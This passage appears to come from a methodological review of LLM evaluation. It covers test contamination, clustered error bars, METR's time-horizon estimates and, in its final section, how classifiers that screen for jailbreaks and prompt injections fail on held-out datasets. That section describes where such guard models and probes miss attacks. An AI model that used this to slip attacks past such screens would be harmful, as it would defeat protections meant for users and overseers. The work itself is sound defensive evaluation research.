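These results cover exact copies of individual questions in pretraining. Semantic duplicates of an MBPP exercise differ because they keep recurring. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest memorization when copies were spread evenly over training. They also found that a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens did not completely forget the copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises in every Olmo 3 training dataset they searched, including those for post-training. Little or no training follows post-training, so the model has little chance to forget them.

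Small models can also memorize a test without learning anything more general. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which requires written solutions to competition problems. Accuracy stayed near zero with ten copies or fewer and jumped at about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to practically zero.

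That is the opposite of the MuSR result, but without contamination these models solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems. A model has to understand a problem to some degree before a reworded copy can help it. For this reason, Bordt and colleagues left reworded copies out of their experiments, expecting that small models would make the effect look too weak.

Schaeffer and colleagues found another sign of memorization by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the accuracy of lightly contaminated models but cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can keep a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution, especially a long one.

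### Post-training and leaked questions

A model that seems to have forgotten a test may still retain something useful from it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. In the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests. By the end, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over the clean ones.

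The researchers then post-trained both versions in the same way on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no test items. Some models learned from worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and a program rewards the good ones. The contaminated models' advantage returned, exceeding 2 points in all but one case and reaching about 4 points in the smallest model.

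These differences are small. Two independent scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions can easily differ by 2 points by chance, and the published error bars do not include variation between training runs. The agreement across models and both subjects is better evidence than any single comparison.

After training on worked solutions, the contaminated models had an extra advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which the researchers had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning can turn leaked questions into more general skill. The gain on HumanEval supports this, but GSMPlus is a less convincing control because it consists of altered GSM8K questions, and the leaked test may have contained near-duplicates of many of them.

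More finetuning can also erase the advantage. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports that large-scale finetuning removed the effect of leaked question-answer pairs in GPT-2 models trained on code. The effect was visible without finetuning, or after fewer than five passes through 500 examples. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that finetuning on the official MATH training problems improved models' predictions of the test solutions if the models had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, and worsened them if they had seen more. The heavily contaminated models lost memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve problems.

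Olmo 3 is one example from the full post-training of a released model. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in a stage where Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the data. The score then rose to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and they attribute this second increase to the copied puzzles in that stage's data. The second increase was 4.5 points, less than half the earlier gain, and ordinary improvement in reasoning may account for some of it.

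None of these experiments settles how large the effect is in today's largest models. The controlled experiments on duplicates stop at 13 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues found that larger models gained more from each copy when the amount of data was held constant, but developers also train larger models on more data, which reduces that gain.

### Practising the format of a test

A developer can raise a benchmark score without training on any of its questions or their duplicates. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean using any knowledge about a test to design the training, such as by adding question-and-answer exercises to pretraining data or choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that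 it makes comparisons between models misleading.

To measure the effect, they compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. They modelled accuracy as

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

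They then finetuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Pretraining computation still explained at least 95% of the variation in the models' scores, so the finetuning had not made all the models equal.

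Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the question format to test whether memorized test questions had also given the newer models an advantage. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the continuation format removed their lead on that test. The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so the newer models were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

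In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) apply the same idea to models finetuned for mathematical reasoning. They train each model with reinforcement learning, first on a single question with a known answer and then on the test questions without their answers. The second stage rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts. According to the original papers, finetuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed the base model by 27 points on average. After this training, that lead almost vanished, though models that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

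One objection to letting models practise on the test questions is that they may adapt to the test. To check this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 at random, let the models practise on one half and scored them on both. The scores on the two halves were nearly identical, so the gain was not limited to the individual questions practised. But the MuSR experiment shows that a gain can extend to a whole benchmark and possibly no further, so the check doesn't establish whether the base model already had the ability or acquired it through practice. Scoring the models on a different kind of mathematics test before and after practice would help to decide.

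### When broad coverage is the aim

All this assumes that a benchmark should measure how a model handles unfamiliar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may instead aim to cover every common task in training. If they succeed, users will rarely ask for anything far from the training data, and test questions that closely resemble training examples will fairly represent what users ask. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a related point with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organizers responded by letting everyone train at altitude instead of banning the practice.

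The objection is sound for some uses, such as writing routine Python functions. The nearly 12-point gain on HumanEval suggests that practice on MBPP exercises helps with other short functions too. Finetuning every model on the same practice data makes their scores comparable, but users still need to know whether those scores apply to other tasks.

A benchmark score predicts performance in the intended use only if training covers that use as well as it covers the benchmark. There is reason to doubt that it usually does, because developers can check benchmark scores while choosing their data but don't see most of the tasks that users will bring. An 87% score on MuSR is accurate for further mysteries from the same generator, but it is no evidence that the 20 extra points will carry over to weighing conflicting witness statements in an insurance claim.

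Spiesberger and colleagues accept that coverage is a legitimate goal but want developers to state when a score depends on it. They also recommend publishing each benchmark score next to a score on a control test from the same field, one where the model does well above chance. If finetuning raises the benchmark score but not the control score, the gain should not count as evidence of general reasoning ability.

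## Near-duplicates inside a test set

Publishing a benchmark score next to a control score helps only if both are precise enough to compare. In the ten-item example, near-duplicates made the score less precise but did not change its expected value, because correlation between items does not affect the expected value of their average. Near-duplicates can make a 500-item test only as precise as a test of about 100 items.

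### From correlation to effective sample size

Suppose a test has k clusters of m items each, such as m versions of each of k arithmetic templates, for a total of n = km items. The model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it has a chance p of solving a randomly chosen item, a single score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between the scores on two items from the same cluster. It is 0 if success on one version of a template does not help predict success on another, and 1 if the model always solves either all versions of a template or none of them.

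The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. For one cluster's total, that is m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Adding up k independent clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score s̄:

Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and n divided by it is the effective sample size. The table shows this calculation for a model with 70% accuracy on 500 items in 50 clusters of 10, with ρ = 0.4.

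| | Ignoring the clusters | Allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 | 4.6 |
| Effective sample size | 500 | 109 |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 95% margin | ±4.0 points | ±8.6 points |

Writing more versions of the same templates barely increases the effective sample size. With 20 versions of each template, the test has 1,000 items but an effective sample size of only 116, and adding more versions can never raise it above k/ρ, or 125. Adding 50 new templates with ten versions each would instead raise it to 217.

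If clusters differ in size, m in the formula becomes Σm_c²/n, where m_c is the size of cluster c. Large clusters therefore raise the design effect disproportionately. The earlier ten-item test has five remora items and five unrelated ones, so m becomes (25 + 5)/10 = 3, and with ρ = 1 the design effect is also 3.

### Clustered standard errors

An analyst can calculate the right error bar without estimating ρ separately. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. Apart from a negligible correction, his formula is equivalent to

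SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c (Σᵢ (sᵢ,c − s̄))²],

where sᵢ,c is the score on item i of cluster c. The analyst subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the differences within each cluster and squares each cluster's total. If a model's successes are scattered, positive and negative differences within a cluster mostly cancel. If successes come together, the differences accumulate and the standard error grows.

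Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both kinds of standard error for the company's models on three benchmarks. In DROP and RACE-H, a cluster is a set of reading questions about one passage. In MGSM, it is one school mathematics problem in ten translations. The last column gives the squared ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Design effect |
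|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 |

DROP's 9,622 questions thus carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The MGSM figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, which is low for translations of the same problem, so a model evidently often solves a problem in one language and fails it in another. For RACE-H the correlation is only about 0.1, and there are few questions per passage, so ignoring the clusters does little harm. An evaluator has to measure the effect for each benchmark, because knowing that questions share a passage or template is not enough to predict it.

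Several attempts at the same question also form a cluster. Miller's remedy is to average each question's attempts first and then calculate the standard error from these averages. If question i has a chance xᵢ of success and the model attempts every question K times, the variance of the test score is

[Var(x) + E(x(1 − x))/K]/n.

If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two terms for K = 1 are 1/12 and 1/6. Four attempts per question then halve the variance, but unlimited attempts cannot remove more than two-thirds of it. Miller's threefold increase comes from different DROP questions that share a passage. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, wrongly attributes the increase to repeated attempts.

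For a statistic more complicated than an average, the analyst can use the cluster bootstrap:

1. From the k clusters, draw k at random with replacement, keeping all the items of each cluster together.
2. Recalculate the statistic on the resulting test.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing single items instead would break up the clusters and give roughly the same narrow margin as the ordinary formula.

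### Counting items or counting clusters

When clusters differ in size, it is also unclear what the average should represent. Suppose a model passes every item in one cluster of 100 and 60% of the items in 40 clusters of 10 each. Its score depends on how much weight each item gets.

| Weight of an item in a cluster of m | Large cluster's share of the total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% |
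| 1/√m | 7% | 63% |
| 1/m | 2% | 61% |

Counting every item equally gives (100 + 240)/500 = 68%, while counting every cluster equally gives (1 + 40 × 0.6)/41 = 61%. This difference comes from the weighting rather than chance, so a longer test with the same mixture would not remove it.

The item average is right if the test reproduces the mixture of cases in the intended use. If the large cluster consists of password-reset requests, and a fifth of help-desk customers do ask for a password reset, 68% is the better forecast. The cluster average is right if each cluster represents an equally important kind of problem, and the large one is large only because its template was easy to vary. The same choice arises for sets of harmful requests in safety tests. If records of actual use exist, they can supply the weights instead. If the large cluster's kind of problem makes up 5% of use, the score should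 be 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 60% = 62%.

Weighting clusters equally can also make a score more precise. With ρ = 0.4, the effective sample size in this example is about 89 with equal cluster weights but about 42 with equal item weights, because a fifth of the item average depends on a single template.

### Correlated prompts and changed rankings

The clusters described so far were known in advance. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for hidden clusters in four benchmarks, using the results of 8 to 14 models on each. For each prompt, they listed which models succeeded (or, for news summaries, how well each model did), then measured how similar the lists were between prompts. For comparison, they repeated the measurement after shuffling each model's results among the prompts, which leaves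 the model's overall accuracy unchanged.

The real lists differed from the shuffled ones on all four benchmarks, though for three of them, whether the difference was significant depended on the statistic. One statistic, the average share of models on which two prompts agree, could not have detected a difference because it depends only on the models' overall accuracies, which shuffling does not change.

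The remaining differences are weaker evidence of clustering than they appear. If two unrelated questions are too hard for every model, their lists are identical. Shuffling destroys this resemblance, so the test can give a significant result even when all the questions are independent, merely because models agree on which ones are hard.

Ailem and colleagues then changed how much each prompt counted. They grouped prompts with similar results and either gave extra weight to some prompts in each group or kept only one per group. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights. A model's accuracy could change by up to 10% on three benchmarks, and the top two models swapped places in about half of the trials on ANLI, a test of logical inference.

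The rankings were fragile, but the random weights do not show that correlated prompts were the reason, because ordinary sampling error is enough to explain the result. With 1,200 unrelated items and 70% accuracy, weights drawn in this way give the score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the highest and lowest scores in 100,000 draws would differ by more than 10 points.

On ANLI, they found that similarity between the prompts' texts did not predict similar results, but similarity between people's explanations of the models' mistakes did. For example, a model could fail two prompts about different subjects because both required addition. An evaluator who clusters prompts by comparing their texts could therefore miss the most important clusters.

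### METR's task families

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses both weights and a bootstrap for its best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people need for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in 79 families in the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

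Families contain between 1 and 20 fairly similar tasks. In a note from March, METR (2026) explains how it fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp[−β(log h − log t)]),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Each task in a family of m has weight 1/√m, the compromise in the middle row of the table above. For a plain average, this rule gives the most precise result if ρ = 1/(1 + √m), which is 0.33 for a family of 4 and 0.18 for a family of 20.

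In each round of the bootstrap, METR draws task families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. The resulting intervals are wide. In a January note, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR regards the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve. To compare curves, it predicts each family's results from a fit that excludes that family, which is a form of blocked validation.

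Repeated attempts at the same task add little information when their results are highly correlated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If about half of all its attempts succeeded, the correlation between attempts at the same task was at least 0.67, so METR's usual six attempts per task are worth at most about 1.4 independent ones.

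Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data using a statistical model that includes task families. In this model, a task's difficulty is the sum of a curve that depends on how long the task takes humans, an effect shared by the family and an effect of the individual task. Another parameter allows for correlation between attempts. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's curve. They also point out that treating correlated results as independent does not necessarily make the estimated curves wrong.

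### Hierarchical models at the UK AI Security Institute

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose hierarchical Bayesian models for data with this kind of structure, where attempts are nested within tasks and tasks within families. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a general tool of the same name that analyses logs from Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations.

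In the simplest hierarchical model, every cluster has its own success rate, and these rates vary around an overall average. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values for the average and the variation, then updates both using the data. The estimate for a single cluster is approximately a compromise between its own results and the overall average, with its own results receiving the weight

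w = mρ/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Suppose the overall average is 70% and ρ is 0.4. If a model passes all ten items of a cluster, w is 0.87 and the estimate for that cluster is 96%. If it passes both items of a cluster of two, w is 0.57 and the estimate is 87%. The statistical model gives an evaluator usable estimates for small clusters, which matters when every task is expensive to run. But the evaluator has to assume how the success rates are distributed, and if there are few clusters, the data can do little to correct a poor assumption.

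### Where the corrections fail

A clustered standard error is reliable only if there are many clusters, because each cluster contributes one total. With k clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average too small by a factor of (k − 1)/k. With five clusters whose totals are normally distributed, the usual 95% interval, 1.96 clustered standard errors on either side of the estimate, contains the true value only about 85% of the time. The analyst can multiply the variance by k/(k − 1) and use the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which for five clusters replaces 1.96 with 2.78. Together, these corrections widen the interval by nearly 60% with five clusters and by only about 4% with 50.

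METR's suite has enough task families overall but too few long tasks to measure the best models. METR now marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Drawing cluster boundaries in the wrong place causes a different error. If an analyst splits each cluster of ten in the 500-item example into two clusters of five, the design effect appears to be 2.6 instead of 4.6, and the calculated margin of error shrinks from 8.6 to 6.5 points. Merging clusters when in doubt avoids this, but it leaves fewer clusters.

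Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks. The drop could have been a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Almost all of the drop came from a group of machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of attempts, compared with 0–50% for Opus 4.5. Judging by their labels, each task is its own family, so the bootstrap draws them independently, even though they all involve optimization, at which Opus 4.6 seems especially good.

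The correlation also depends on the model. A model that guesses at random has an intraclass correlation of 0, even if all the questions come from one template. Training data can raise the correlation. Suppose a model passes 60% of items, with no correlation within templates, and then trains on near-duplicates of items from three in every ten templates. If it now passes every version of those templates, its expected score rises to 72% and its intraclass correlation rises from 0 to 0.17. With ten versions per template, the design effect rises from 1 to 2.5. The contamination therefore inflates the score and makes it less precise, and an analyst who reuses an uncontaminated model's design effect will miss the loss of precision.

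### Comparing two models on the same items

Evaluators usually want to know which of two models is better, and for this they can let some of the uncertainty cancel. If both models take the same test, a difficult set of items lowers both scores. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the models' scores on each item. For unclustered items, the standard error of the average difference is

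√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. For clustered items, the analyst applies the clustered formula to the differences. The intraclass correlation that matters is then that of the differences, which can be much lower than that of the scores.

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 76% on the 500-item test, each with ρ = 0.4, and that r is 0.5.

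| Analysis | 95% margin for the 6-point lead |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, ignoring clusters | ±5.5 points |
| Separate scores, allowing for clusters | ±11.8 points |
| Paired, ρ of the differences 0.1 | ±5.4 points |
| Paired, ρ of the differences 0.4 | ±8.3 points |

If both models score poorly on the same templates, most of the cluster effect cancels and the 6-point lead is statistically significant. If model B's lead comes from a few templates that it almost always gets right, the differences within those clusters all favour B, and the lead could be chance because so few templates contribute to it. Near-duplicates of test items in only one model's training data would produce this pattern.

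The same calculation can be used to find how many questions a test needs. In an example from Miller, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions. If the questions came in clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between the differences within each cluster, it would take about 1,840.

METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals do not account for the tasks the models share. Two models' intervals can overlap even if one model does better on nearly every family. The trend across models is also steadier than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.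 But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because errors in the human times move all the models' horizons similarly.

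## Classifiers that screen for attacks: random splits against held-out datasets

If a random split puts members of the same cluster in both training and test data, the score is biased as well as less certain. Classifiers that screen prompts for attacks are prone to this, because researchers usually train and test them on a pool of public datasets, and prompts in one dataset often share an author, a format or a template. These classifiers are also the closest counterpart to the African biomass map, because the evaluator chooses the training data and can hold out any part of it.

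### Guard models and linear probes

A screening classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is malicious. Malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful material, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions planted in an email or other material that an AI agent reads). Some classifiers, called guard models, are language models that read the prompt's text. Others are linear probes, which read the internal state of the model they protect.

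As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe takes the list h from one layer and one token, usually near the end of the prompt, and calculates

P(malicious) = 1/(1 + exp[−(w·h + b)]).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe takes almost no extra compute to run because the model computes h anyway.

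To get enough data, researchers combine datasets of attacks with datasets of ordinary prompts, shuffle them and split them at random into training and test sets. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, is often above 0.99.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested whether such scores carry over to unfamiliar datasets. Fomin trained linear probes on a pool of 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and scored the probes by both random five-fold cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) validation. LODO means training on all datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset, so it is blocked validation with datasets as the blocks. Fomin merged two datasets that had the same aim and set-up, which left 17 blocks.

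On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in random cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Under LODO, the classifier therefore had an 8.8% chance of ranking a malicious prompt below a harmless one, instead of 0.4%. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets also gave a high AUC (0.997), because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower under LODO than in random cross-validation, and the gap was largest for the two smallest models.

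The next table gives the probe's accuracy on the six datasets with official test sets.

| Dataset | Rest of the dataset in training | Whole dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (ordinary business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
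| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap of 2.5 points could be chance. The larger gaps are far too big to be chance. Results also varied between datasets of the same kind. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but the scores when they were held out were 91% and 43%. Results varied between models too, with the probe on Llama catching 98.9% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset and the probe on the smallest model catching none.

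The published 95% confidence interval for the LODO score, 0.911 to 0.915, is far too narrow as a guide to performance on a new dataset, because it treats prompts as independent. The probe's accuracy varies widely across the datasets, and there are only 17 of them. If each dataset counts as one observation, the average accuracy is 80.6%, with a standard error of about 4 points.

The AUC under LODO pools the scores of 17 different probes, so it compares a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another. Random cross-validation largely avoids this problem. The probes' scales differ considerably, with the best threshold for flagging a prompt ranging from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Part of the 8.4-point gap may therefore come from inconsistent scales rather than from a failure to tell attacks from harmless prompts within a dataset. Both problems would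 hurt a product with a single fixed threshold.

### Recognizing the dataset

Six of the 17 datasets are wholly malicious and five are wholly harmless. Together they contain 61% of the prompts, and for these, recognizing the source is enough to know the label. A program that could not read the prompts, and only ranked them by the share of malicious prompts in their source dataset, would get an AUC of about 0.97 on this pool. That is higher than the probe's score under LODO, even though the program would be useless on a new dataset.

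Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from, based on its activations. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the probe, and 96.6% using a transformed version of activations from an earlier layer, compared with about 6% for random guessing. A prompt's activations therefore reveal its dataset, much as rainfall and reflected light revealed a forest pixel's location.

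To check whether probes do use the source as a shortcut, Fomin looked at five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, leaving out a sixth that is 95% malicious. Accuracy on these was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than in random cross-validation. In a mixed dataset, the source reveals much less about whether a prompt is malicious, so wholly malicious and wholly harmless datasets cannot fully explain the gap. The two kinds of prompt within a dataset may also differ in ways specific to that dataset, for instance because its makers collected them from different places.

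Holding out a dataset can also create a misleading pattern in the remaining data. The Enron emails are harmless, while two other datasets, LLMail and BIPIA, contain many emails with injected instructions and are at least 95% malicious. With Enron held out, most of the obvious email collections left in training are attacks, which may be why the probe flagged 17% of the Enron emails. A company that trained on both kinds of email would probably do better. LODO can therefore underestimate performance, as large spatial blocks did for the Amazon map.

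### Seven corrections

If a probe relies on recognizing the dataset, removing the information that identifies it should improve the probe's LODO score. Fomin tried seven corrections, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one, the last in the table, on Gemma-3-27B.

| Correction | Change in LODO score (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalize the classifier if a second one can tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
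| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Set identified shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the corrections came close to closing the gap. The second is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions barely changed the score, so the directions that identify the dataset evidently also help to identify attacks. But the average combines large opposite effects, since accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail and fell by 34 on InjecAgent.

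To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept. If feature j has weight wⱼ in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i is left out, its retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾/wⱼ.

A feature with a retention of 0.1 loses nine-tenths of its weight when one particular dataset is missing. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama. The count depends strongly on the cut-off, ranging from 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 28 at 0.7.

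Removing all the identified shortcuts lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features made up for the loss. The shortcuts may be a symptom of how the classifier learned from the pool, but Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap, and the experiment provides no evidence that they do.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the training data no longer covers some kinds of attack. When LODO leaves out Mosscap, it removes nearly all the examples of password extraction, so the probe has to recognize a kind of attack it has hardly seen. Another of Fomin's experiments supports this. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench averaged 71.1% when each was held out separately but 44.6% when both were held out together, so training on one had improved the probe's accuracy on the other.

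### Small classifiers on unfamiliar sources

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared random and source-separated splits for classifiers that read the prompt's text. After removing exact duplicates, they had 43,523 prompts from nine sources. For the random split they shuffled all nine sources together, and for the source-separated split they trained on four and tested on the other five. In the table, LightGBM and the random forest use decision trees and the frequencies of words and character sequences, while DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma-2B are language models that the researchers finetuned. Recall is the share of attacks that a classifier flags, and F1 combines it with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks.

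| Classifier | Recall, random split | Recall, new sources | F1, random split | F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.1% | 6.0% | 0.960 | 0.114 |
| LightGBM | 95.9% | 26.0% | 0.968 | 0.412 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 95.5% | 47.9% | 0.963 | 0.645 |
| Gemma-2B | 97.1% | 66.5% | 0.974 | 0.795 |

All four classifiers score about equally well on the random split. On new sources, Gemma-2B finds eleven times as many attacks as the random forest, so the choice of split affects which classifier a company would buy and how much the company would trust it.

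The F1 scores on the new sources are hard to interpret because 97% of those prompts are malicious. A program that flags every prompt would get an F1 of 0.985 there, higher than any classifier in the table. Recall is more comparable between the two tests. The new sources also differ from the training sources in phrasing and structure, so the drop reflects unfamiliar kinds of prompt as well as the loss of near-duplicates.

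Majhi and colleagues designed a pipeline in which LightGBM classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a larger model. On the new sources, LightGBM confidently labelled 72% of the attacks harmless, so they never reached the larger model.

Two higher scores in the same work are weaker evidence of generalization than they appear. Gemma-2B reached an F1 of 0.997 on the five sources, but it had been trained on the random mixture of all nine. Given the proportions of that split, about 70% of the test prompts should have been in its training data, unless the researchers removed them. Mamba-130M, a small language model with a different design, scored 0.981, but Majhi and colleagues do not report keeping the five sources out of its training data. It also wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

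### What the probes respond to

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes under harsher conditions. They trained the probes on one malicious and one harmless dataset, so source and label coincided completely. Accuracy on a random 20% held out from the same data was above 98% for every model. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not in the training data, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests. On an unfamiliar harmless dataset, they were right 79–95% of the time. A simple classifier based on short word sequences did nearly as well as the probes on the random split, so high scores there did not require understanding harm.

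To see what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. A request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of these new requests as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of two of the datasets, the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The rewording kept the subject innocent, so the original phrasing must have caused the false positives.

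This is more direct evidence of a shortcut than Fomin found, because it comes from changing the suspected cue in the prompt and measuring the effect. But these probes had very narrow training data. Both studies tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench. Probes trained with a single malicious dataset caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench requests, depending on the training dataset, while Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets other than AdvBench, caught 91%. The probes differed in some other respects, but more varied training data probably accounts for much of the improvement. Fomin's probe still missed more than half of the requests in HarmBench.

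### Guard models on newly written prompts

Outsiders would have to retrain a finished guard model to run a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test on it, but they can compare its accuracy on public prompts and on new ones. Young (2025) made this comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

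These figures do not measure how much familiarity with the public prompts helped. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A program that never flags anything would therefore score about 31 points lower on the new set, without having been trained on anything. Young also wrote the new prompts to be difficult, and accepts that the results do not prove contamination. A fairer test would need new prompts with the same difficulty and the same share of harmless cases as the public ones.

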